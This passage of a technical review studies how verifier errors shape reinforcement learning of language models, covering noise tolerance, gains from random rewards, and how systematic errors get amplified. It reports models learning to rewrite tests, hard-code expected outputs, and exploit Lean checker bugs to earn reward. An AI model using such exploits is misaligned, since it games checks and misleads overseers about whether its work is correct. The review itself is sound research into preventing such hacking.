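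(Rad and colleagues cite their J = 0.3 runs as support for these late formulas. But the formulas favour the verifier without false negatives, and that run did worse. At 12.8% accuracy the policy was nowhere near the late stage.)

In theory, training reaches the same final performance with all three verifiers, but a 1/t curve can seem to have levelled off long before it has. Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 updates are too few to show what performance their noisy runs would eventually reach.

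### Does more compute close the gap?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* that sampling more responses per problem raised accuracy but did not close the gap between runs with and without verifier errors. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They tried every combination of false-positive and false-negative rates (δFP and δFN) from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, with 8, 16 or 32 responses per problem. In the formula they fitted to the larger model's final scores, each doubling of the responses raises scores by 3.4 percentage points, while raising both error rates from 0 to 0.4 lowers them by about 18 points.

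The formula adds the effect of the number of responses to the effect of noise, so it gives the same gap at any number of responses and can't show whether the gap narrows. In a separate comparison with equal rates of both errors, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 30% errors and 64 responses per problem beat the same model with an exact verifier and 4 responses. Extra sampling can therefore make up for noise, though in this case it used 16 times as many responses per problem.

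Mitsuhashi and colleagues also report that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but their fits give this only weak support. In the fit to the smaller model's final scores, a false-positive rate of 0.5 lowers the score by 14 points, and an equal false-negative rate lowers it by 10. For the larger model, either kind of error alone at that rate slightly raises the fitted accuracy, by about 5 points for false positives and 2.5 for false negatives. Each setting was run only once, so differences this small are weak evidence.

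More importantly, the experiment varied the number of sampled responses, not the t in Rad and colleagues' equation. Sampling more responses makes each update less erratic but doesn't add updates, and every run made a single pass over the data. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off in preliminary runs, but a slow 1/t tail would also appear to level off.

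They also used a KL penalty, and with a penalty Rad and colleagues' own theory predicts a permanent gap. The penalty pulls z back towards its starting value z₀ with strength β, and p settles where the two forces balance:

β(z − z₀) = −η (J/σ) p(1 − p)

Suppose the policy starts at 50% accuracy and β is a tenth of η. With an exact verifier, accuracy settles at about 93%. With δFP = 0.2 and δFN = 0.1, it settles at about 88%, and further training doesn't raise it. So the experiment can't show whether the persistent gap on GSM8K comes from too few updates, the penalty, or both.

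In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training tolerated much more noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted the test results for its whole group of responses with a probability equal to the noise rate. Averaged over two late evaluations, the score was within 1 point of the noise-free 89.0% at every rate up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. It fell sharply once the rate reached 40%. These estimates are imprecise because the validation set had only 90 problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

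Inverting the rewards of a whole group does less harm than flipping them independently. Inversion turns every advantage in the group into its exact negative, so at 20% noise the average advantage is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 times the original. A group in which every response passes still produces no update. Independent errors create differences within such a group, so training penalises correct answers. For a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that 10% noise reduces learning speed to 80% of normal with whole-group inversion and to about 62% with independent flips. In Plesner and colleagues' runs at 10% noise, the best score was 89.1% with whole-group inversion and 86.4% with independent flips, though the second figure comes from only two runs.

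Plesner and colleagues' design also can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. When they set the two rates separately, they decided at random whether to flip all the passes in a group, and separately whether to flip all the failures. If only one set is flipped, every response gets the same reward and the group provides no learning signal. If both are flipped, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chance of either outcome.

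Other models tolerate less noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate. In another, by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute losses like these partly to a fixed number of passes and a KL penalty. They also report that restoring clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, recovered about 6 points in a short test.

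Limited compute can explain why a noisy run lags behind, but not why one collapses while J is positive. Chance, which the equation leaves out, may explain the collapse. The useful part of an update is proportional to J, while the random part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so keeping the same ratio between them at J = 0.4 takes about six times as many responses as at J = 1. Mitsuhashi and colleagues likewise found that more responses stabilised training most when the error rate was high. A direct test of the equation's predicted endpoint would require training without a KL penalty, with large groups, for many times as long as the noise-free run needs.

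### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains from rewards assigned by coin toss, which have J = 0 and should teach a model nothing. These rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers, which makes J negative, produced gains of 15 points or more. The J = 0 verifier in Rad and colleagues' code experiment, also a coin toss, added only 0.6 points.

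Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the form of code, which is associated with better answers. This explanation would fit a gap in Rad and colleagues' theory, which leaves out clipping because its effect is proportional to η² and so negligible beside a reward signal proportional to η. When J = 0, that signal vanishes and only the small terms, including clipping, remain.

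Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated a bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models. They argue that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce, so training harms it less. That explains why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but it is less clear why they would improve it.

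Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed only 3.8%. On a benchmark without such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also suggests that a mismatched prompt format lowered the base model's starting score. If so, some of the improvement only made up for that initial drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticise several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for starting scores that differ from official or standardised evaluations.

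Contamination can't be the full explanation, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2, a model with public training checkpoints. They trained two versions on the same responses with the same random rewards, one saved at the end of general pre-training and the other shortly after the developers switched to a more curated data mixture. With responses written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. Individual runs varied enormously. With responses from the earlier version, the later one gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%.

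When J = 0, the policy wanders without direction, so a wide spread between runs is expected. The positive average is harder to explain. Random changes to a model's parameters can cancel out on average and still raise its average accuracy, because a score of 13.5% has far more room to rise than to fall. But the earlier version started even lower, at 2.5%, and gained less, so the model's existing abilities must matter too. Mao and colleagues also tested replacing the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run got above 23% when that instruction was removed as well. The gains seem to come from making the model use a skill it already has.

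So a reward that carries no information about correctness can still change accuracy, through side effects that the J equation omits. Noisy-reward experiments therefore need a comparison run with random rewards, especially when they use Qwen models on old mathematics benchmarks. Lv and colleagues included such a run by flipping the rewards for half the questions. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn in that run, which makes its strong result with 40% of rewards flipped more convincing.

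### One error rate for every wrong answer

Rad and colleagues' result depends on δFP being the same for every wrong answer. No mistake then earns more reward on average than another, and in their model training also spreads the remaining mistakes more evenly, because it reduces the most common ones most. Experiments that flip verdicts at random build in the same assumption. Suppose instead that a verifier's only error is to always accept one kind of wrong answer, which initially makes up 1% of the policy's mistakes. J starts at 0.99, but as training removes the other mistakes, the accepted kind makes up a growing share of those that remain, so δFP climbs towards 1 and J falls towards 0.

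## Systematic verifier errors and when training amplifies them

If a verifier always accepts a certain wrong answer, that answer gets the same reward as a correct one. The reward then favours neither, so the result depends on how training divides probability between them.

### Training as a filter

The ideal optimiser described earlier keeps this division as it was in the starting policy, π₀. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, the best policy gives response y to prompt x the probability

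π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the response's reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Accepted responses all have the same reward, so the ratio between any two of them doesn't change.

Li, Pandey and Chen use this result as their baseline in *Wrong the Same Way*. In this baseline, training removes rejected responses and keeps the accepted ones in the same proportions, so the trained policy's share of hacked responses matches their share among the starting model's accepted responses.

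The hacked share is constant only within each prompt. If the verifier accepts 80% of responses to an easy prompt, 5% of them wrong, and 10% of responses to a hard prompt, half of them wrong, then 10% of all accepted responses are wrong. Once filtering has raised acceptance to 100% on both prompts, this share rises to 27.5%, because the hard prompt now supplies half of the accepted responses. Average correctness also rises, from 40.5% to 72.5%. A rising overall hacked share can therefore be a side effect of filtering, but falling correctness can't, because filtering raises the probability of a correct answer on every prompt where there is one. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the shares for each prompt, a measure they call the *hack fraction*.

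### How gradient steps change the mix

Actual training takes small gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and these steps don't preserve the mix. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response to a prompt, and each response's probability is proportional to e^score. If V is the pass rate, a gradient step raises the score of an accepted response with probability π in proportion to π(1 − V). For one accepted error, H, and one correct answer, G,

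rate of change of log(π_H/π_G) = (π_H − π_G)(1 − V)

When two responses earn the same reward, the more common one gains on the other. This can favour a single trick over correct work even when correct work is more common overall. Suppose eight correct solutions have a probability of 5% each, and one trick has 10%. The trick's score rises twice as fast as any correct solution's, so its share of rewarded responses grows from the initial 20%.

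Moya and colleagues derive general conditions for a policy with any parameters, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct response and that training follows the exact gradient. With acceptance p and hacked share q, correctness, p(1 − q), falls while reward rises whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost to a larger hacked share, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Suppose acceptance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the hacked share rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Correctness falls from 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Using the averages of the starting and ending values, higher acceptance adds 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 and the larger hacked share removes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Correctness would still have improved if the hacked share had stayed below 0.4.

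What makes the hacked share grow in the first place? Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each is the direction in which a small change of parameters makes that group more likely fastest. Then

rate of change of log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ]

The last term, *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows.

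The other term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive if the changes that make correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely relative to correct responses. Suppose the policy attends more to the visible tests when it writes correct programs than when it writes rejected ones, and attends to them even more when it merely copies their expected outputs. Training it to attend to the tests would then favour copying. If the changes that favour correct responses instead make accepted errors less likely relative to correct responses, leakage is negative, and it can outweigh hack bias while q is small.

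Moya and colleagues tested these conditions on an artificial problem with eight prompts, 48 possible responses to each and four parameters. They compared three runs with the same verifier and response features. Initial leakage was −1 and initial hack bias was 4q, so the formula predicts that the hacked share will start to grow only if it is above 25%. When the share started at 10%, both acceptance and correctness improved. When it started at 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and when it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

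They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 30% correct responses, 30% incorrect responses that the verifier would accept, and 40% responses that it would reject. If the model reproduced those proportions on every prompt, training that only filtered out rejected responses would leave about 50% correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This is severe over-optimisation, though the design made it likely because copying the hint is much easier than applying the rules and always satisfies the verifier.

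### One wrong answer on many prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning on one prompt changes its responses to others. Li and colleagues work out what this does to a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on some prompts and rejects on others. Suppose the answer is 97, on a set of multiplication problems. Where the verifier accepts it, its advantage is 1 − V, so training makes it more likely. Where the verifier rejects it, its advantage is −V, so training makes it less likely. If the policy writes 97 equally often on every prompt, and a step on any prompt affects it equally on all the others, the net push is proportional to

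u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

where u, the error's *universality*, is the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts it. An answer accepted on three-quarters of the prompts gets an upward push until the pass rate reaches 75%, then a downward one. An answer accepted on one prompt in 64 gets a downward push almost from the start. Correct answers mostly differ from prompt to prompt, so they get little push of this kind in either direction.

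In practice a policy makes a given mistake more often on some prompts than on others, so u has to be an average over prompts, weighted by how often the policy makes the mistake on each prompt and how strongly learning on that prompt affects the others. If the policy makes a mistake only on prompts where the verifier accepts it, the verifier never penalises it, however few those prompts are.

To test this, Li and colleagues used a transformer with 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible response. It multiplied numbers from 2 to 9, giving 64 prompts with 100 possible two-digit answers each. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each prompt. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the verifier's error rate. They first trained the model on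 examples that included some of the accepted errors, after which its accuracy was 44.1% and its hack fraction was 0.128.

After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the hack fraction was 0.025 and true accuracy was 97.4% when each wrong answer earned reward on only one prompt. When one wrong answer earned reward on all prompts, the hack fraction was 0.160 and true accuracy was 84.0%. The hack fraction clearly fell from its starting value in the first case, but the change in the second is unclear. The ten runs behind the 0.160 average ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 is below the starting value.

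The direction of change also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. These are average changes in the hack fraction under Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into updates:

| Learning rate | Each error accepted on 1 prompt | One error accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

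In the right-hand column, the verifier accepted at least 99.7% of responses at every learning rate, so a developer watching the reward would have seen almost no difference between these runs. The hack fraction rose with universality at every learning rate where training converged, under Adam, GRPO and plain gradient descent. Whether it ended above or below its starting value depended on the step size. Larger steps also increased hacking in a control policy with no shared parameters, so parameter sharing can't be the only cause of amplification.

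Universality matters because the prompts share a transformer. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy, universality no longer had a detectable effect. When the verifier accepted the same error on every prompt, using separate copies reduced hacking by 0.090, and accuracy reached 95.9%.

The u − V rule is much less precise than this control, and the effects it leaves out are about as large as the one it describes. Even with measured weights instead of equal ones, it correctly predicted the direction of the cross-prompt effect for only 70% of individual prompts, though for 93% of averages over prompts.

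In the same experiments, Li and colleagues compared two ways to repair a verifier, each of which removed 64 errors it had accepted, one per prompt. At a learning rate of 0.001, removing the error common to all prompts gave a final accuracy 8 points higher than removing scattered errors. At 0.003, the gap was 38 points. Without shared parameters, most of the 8-point gap remained, but most of the 38-point gap disappeared.

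A KL penalty brings training closer to the filter. When the verifier accepted each error on only one prompt, training without the penalty was removing those errors, but a strong penalty returned the hack fraction to its starting value and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty therefore helps only if the starting policy's mix of accepted responses is better than the one training would reach.

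### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors in larger models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and added one kind of error at a time to an exact verifier. These are the models' accuracies on 500 new problems:

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
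| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% using the same sampling as in training, so the verifiers that accepted near misses or "Certainly" still produced large gains, but performance levelled off early. With near misses, the verifier accepted almost every response by about step 50, which left little difference in reward to learn from. With "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. OLMo3-32B showed the same three patterns in shorter runs.

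The two keywords had different effects because learning to use each one also led the model to a different way of answering. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the arithmetic correctly, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this association by averaging the true advantage of the starting model's responses that contained a given phrase. They call the average *conditional advantage*. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are more often correct than other responses to the same problem. They then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase that the verifier always accepted. Four of the results show the pattern:

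| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that accompanied correct answers became more common, and performance levelled off. Phrases that accompanied wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to disappear if they were rare. Moya and colleagues' formula could explain why the starting frequency mattered. If learning to be correct makes an error less likely, leakage is negative, and hack bias can overcome it only when the error is already common.

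A low initial error rate is poor evidence that a verifier is safe. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting only those on one side of the correct answer, the verifier made fewer errors at first. But the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the errors now rewarded consistent over- or underestimation. The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were exact.

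Training also depends heavily on how reliably the verifier accepts an error. When the verifier accepted wrong responses containing "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the error. Unless the verifier always accepts the error, a wrong response that exploits it earns less on average than a correct one, so the reward still favours correctness.

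Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. If the verifier rejected every answer on some topic, the policy would have nothing to learn from there.

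Plateaus were also easier to prevent. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough, while preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The policy usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Cheating learned from demonstrations

In these experiments the researchers chose the verifier errors. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a task with an obvious loophole and observed which ones used it. The model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. It returns a solution file and a test file that checks the solution, and it can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The researchers measure true reward by checking the solution against the original problem.

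Of eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained directly on this reward, six improved at the game without learning to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and their true reward stopped improving. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could not reach 57, so it changed the target to 175, the result of an expression it had already tried.

Next, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% (fewer than 200) in which o4-mini had cheated. Fine-tuning alone left the models' cheating rates near zero. During reinforcement learning, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, learned to cheat, and they did so on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still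 almost never cheated.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. So those examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the cheating. They also determined how the model cheated, which was almost always by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had. In separate runs with 2,000 examples, three smaller models began to cheat later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also reports that training on the test reward quickly led to cheating in this environment after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating.

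Filtering may explain some of the rise in cheating from near zero to 96%, but not all of it. o4-mini cheated when it could not find a solution. If the trained models did the same, cheating would have made up a large share of their accepted responses on hard problems, and a pure filter would have made it the usual response there. But filtering can't reduce correctness, and true reward fell in both Qwen models as cheating spread, so training must have replaced correct solutions with cheating on problems that the models could solve.

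The effect extended beyond the game. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with a few of the tests visible. Another model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had exploited them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of these solutions judged to have exploited the tests rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. The method also changed, from rewriting the test to hard-coding its expected outputs, so the models had learned something more general than a specific edit.

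### Inherited or amplified

Li and colleagues suggest that universality could explain why studies of reward hacking disagree. They cite a preregistered experiment in which Zhang compared training on leaky and repaired test suites. Zhang found that the trained model's wrong programs were ones the starting model already produced. Gaps in test suites usually differ from task to task, so a wrong program that passes one suite is little help in passing another, whereas rewriting the test in Countdown-Code works on every problem. This difference would explain why hacking grew in Countdown-Code but not in Zhang's experiment.

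The explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and no one has measured weighted universality in either setting. Zhang's results also don't fit it fully. At moderate learning rates, training removed most of the narrowly accepted errors from Li and colleagues' small model, whereas Zhang found no clear change.

Knowing that an exploit works on every problem isn't enough to predict which models will learn to use it. The Countdown-Code trick worked on every problem for all eight models, yet six did not discover it without demonstrations, and Llama-3.1-8B did not adopt it even with them. Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted "let me verify" on every problem, but the phrase still disappeared. The starting policy has to trigger the error often enough for training to reinforce it, and the habits that come with the error have to survive as the policy learns to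 answer correctly. If those habits are compatible with correct work, as with "Certainly", the result is a plateau, even though the policy exploits the verifier on almost every response.

Model size is a further reason for caution, because the evidence that shared parameters cause the effect comes from a network thousands of times smaller than the language models in the other experiments. In that network, a shared error is exactly the same two digits, but a language model can use the same habit, such as approximating or copying expected outputs, on prompts that have no answer in common. Narrow errors might then behave like universal ones, which would make per-task gaps in test suites less safe than Zhang's results suggest. Li and colleagues propose estimating weighted universality from the gradients of a real language model before training, then checking whether it predicts which errors grow.

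## How exact checkable rewards are in practice: proofs, answers, tests, instructions and agent tasks

Whether training amplifies a verifier's errors depends on which errors the verifier accepts, and that depends on how much of the task it checks. Developers use verifiable rewards as different as proof checkers, which examine every step of a formal proof, and programs that count the numbers in a response, which check almost none of what the user asked for.

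### Formal proofs

In Lean, the policy writes a proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that the code proves the theorem as written. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel guarantees nothing else. It doesn't check that the formal statement is a correct translation of the original mathematical problem, or that the software around it passes on the proof and reports the verdict correctly.

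Translation is error-prone, partly because of Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and for natural numbers it defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a statement that looks right can mean something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could prove that there was a defect. (This doesn't mean that 4% of problems are defective, because the versions overlap and one benchmark supplied about half of the proven defects.)

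How a defect affects training depends on its type. If the formal statement is false, every attempt gets a reward of 0 and GRPO learns nothing from it. Two models solved none of 20 unprovable statements, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. If the statement is too weak, the policy gets full reward for solving an easier problem. The AI system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Paul Erdős had intended. If the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a policy can earn reward by finding the contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how defects change benchmark scores, not what policies learn from them.

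The clearest case of a trained policy exploiting Lean involved the software around the kernel. In versions before 4.20.0, a command called "apply?" could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, trained partly on Lean's verdicts, used this bug in at least three of its claimed proofs. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, later checked what every accepted proof relied on. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, they discarded 4 of the 7-billion-parameter model's accepted proofs at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128. With a search procedure guiding the attempts, they discarded 11 and 19, though they don't claim that the search caused the increase. The counts suggest that training had rewarded the trick, but they come from evaluation, so they don't show how often it did.

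The kernel can also be wrong, and in 2026 AI systems helped people find several ways to fool it. In July, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both the kernel and an independent checker accepted it. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another programmer traced the bug on 28 July and they pushed a fix within an hour of his report. In September, Lean closed three more loopholes, which an OpenAI researcher had reported after using the company's internal models. Exploiting one of them required overflowing a counter on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The false proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof”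 of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text.

Several of these bugs allow a proof of False, from which every other statement follows. Such a bug has the highest possible universality, because one trick would earn reward on every theorem. But it is hard to find by accident, since all three September bugs need deliberately constructed input and the July bug that Hulin found needs a malicious program running alongside the kernel. The July bug does not affect Comparator, a tool that checks an untrusted proof separately against a trusted statement.

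It is uncertain whether reinforcement learning would find such bugs. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods practitioners bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. Max expects that one will. Thomas bets against it because exploits tend to be brittle. For example, the malformed definition in the fake Collatz proof produces an error when written as ordinary source code. Both think that models will try to cheat, and Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their bugs in deliberate tests or found some while gaming a reward. Brittleness offers less protection during training, where any proof that passes the automatic check earns its reward and experts don't read the millions of proofs.

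Even a bug-free kernel would show only that a statement is provable in Lean's theory. For many theorems, if the theory is consistent, a provable statement must also be true. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) considers claims that no counterexample exists, where a computation can confirm any counterexample. If such a claim were false, the theory could prove that a counterexample exists, so also proving the claim would make the theory inconsistent.

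### Final answers

An answer checker compares only the final answer with a stored one, so the policy can also earn reward by guessing correctly. Suppose it reasons correctly on 20% of questions and guesses on the rest. With four options per question, it guesses correctly on another 20% of questions, so half of the accepted responses are lucky. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so if guesses were spread evenly over that range, only about 0.4% of accepted responses would be lucky.

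Lucky guesses resemble random verifier errors. A guess at a four-option question earns 0.25 on average and correct reasoning earns 1, so training still favours reasoning. But shortcuts that reliably give the right answer can earn as much as reasoning. A policy asked for the hundredth term of a sequence might work out the first five, spot a pattern and extrapolate without proving anything. If this usually works, the checker rewards it as much as a valid derivation, which teaches the policy a bad habit if the designer wants proofs. Still, the gains Tu and colleagues describe under their stricter version of Pass@k suggest that better answers don't come only from worse reasoning.

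Scientific results need more complicated checks, such as comparing a fitted curve with a reference within some tolerance. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had an AI agent try to cheat on 61 tasks of this kind, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading, and it failed on all of them. Rajan then corrupted correct outputs for 40 tasks in known ways, and five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted results with all the locations missing. The agent had scored 0 on four of those five tasks and had not finished the other, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a grader is sound.

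### Test suites

The previous section's experiment with leaky and repaired test suites is the most careful study of how gaps in tests affect training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) fixed the main analyses in advance and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. In half the runs, programs earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other half, they had to pass a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task.

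After 400 steps, the policies trained on the larger test suites scored 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out tasks than those trained on the original tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The policies trained on the original tests had earned 8.4 points more reward during training, so the training curve overstated their ability, but the leaks in those tests did little measurable harm.

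Of the programs that passed the original tests during training, 8.8% failed the larger set. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these failures under written rules and judged 48% of the programs to be wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as generated tests that rejected correct code. So about 4% of all rewarded programs contained real bugs. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set did not grow over the 400 steps or in a continuation to 800.

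Training could have amplified these errors. In 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger set, so all the positive advantage went to those programs. But the errors had little in common. On the task behind the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. Experiments with two other small models also found a negligible average effect on held-out tasks.

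Zhang scored every policy with the larger suites, which should favour the policies trained on them. But those suites also rejected some correct programs, which may have slowed those policies' learning. The experiment therefore shows that replacing these particular tests gained little for small models on short tasks, but not what would happen with a perfect verifier or with a larger model that could recognise and exploit weak tests.

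Tests in real software projects have more complicated gaps. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a project's bug report and writes a patch (a change to the code), which the project's tests then check. Rajan asked Claude models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests, then compared each patch's behaviour with that of the reference fix.

| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where a case in the bug report shows the difference |
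|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is safer to rely on, because a patch that differs from the reference elsewhere may be a valid alternative. The last row is closest to training, but even there the attacker could read the tests. The sample was small, with 49 tasks from two projects.

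These figures count opportunities, which models that simply try to solve a task seem to use much less often. On DeepSWE, a similar benchmark, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed that 12 were wrong, so at least 0.9% of them were. TestJack, an audit that used a different rule for calling a patch wrong, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined.

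Rajan also examined successful solutions that developers had used to fine-tune a coding model. Of 873 that had passed their tests, a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. One solution checked for the random seeds that the tests used and looked up the expected answers in a table. But a wrong fix need not contain a reusable trick, so the 6.9% is not directly comparable to the 1.2% that was enough to seed cheating in Countdown-Code. In another training set, seven of the nine wrong fixes that Rajan confirmed were merely incomplete or broke something else. Rajan makes no claim about how any of these wrong solutions affected training.

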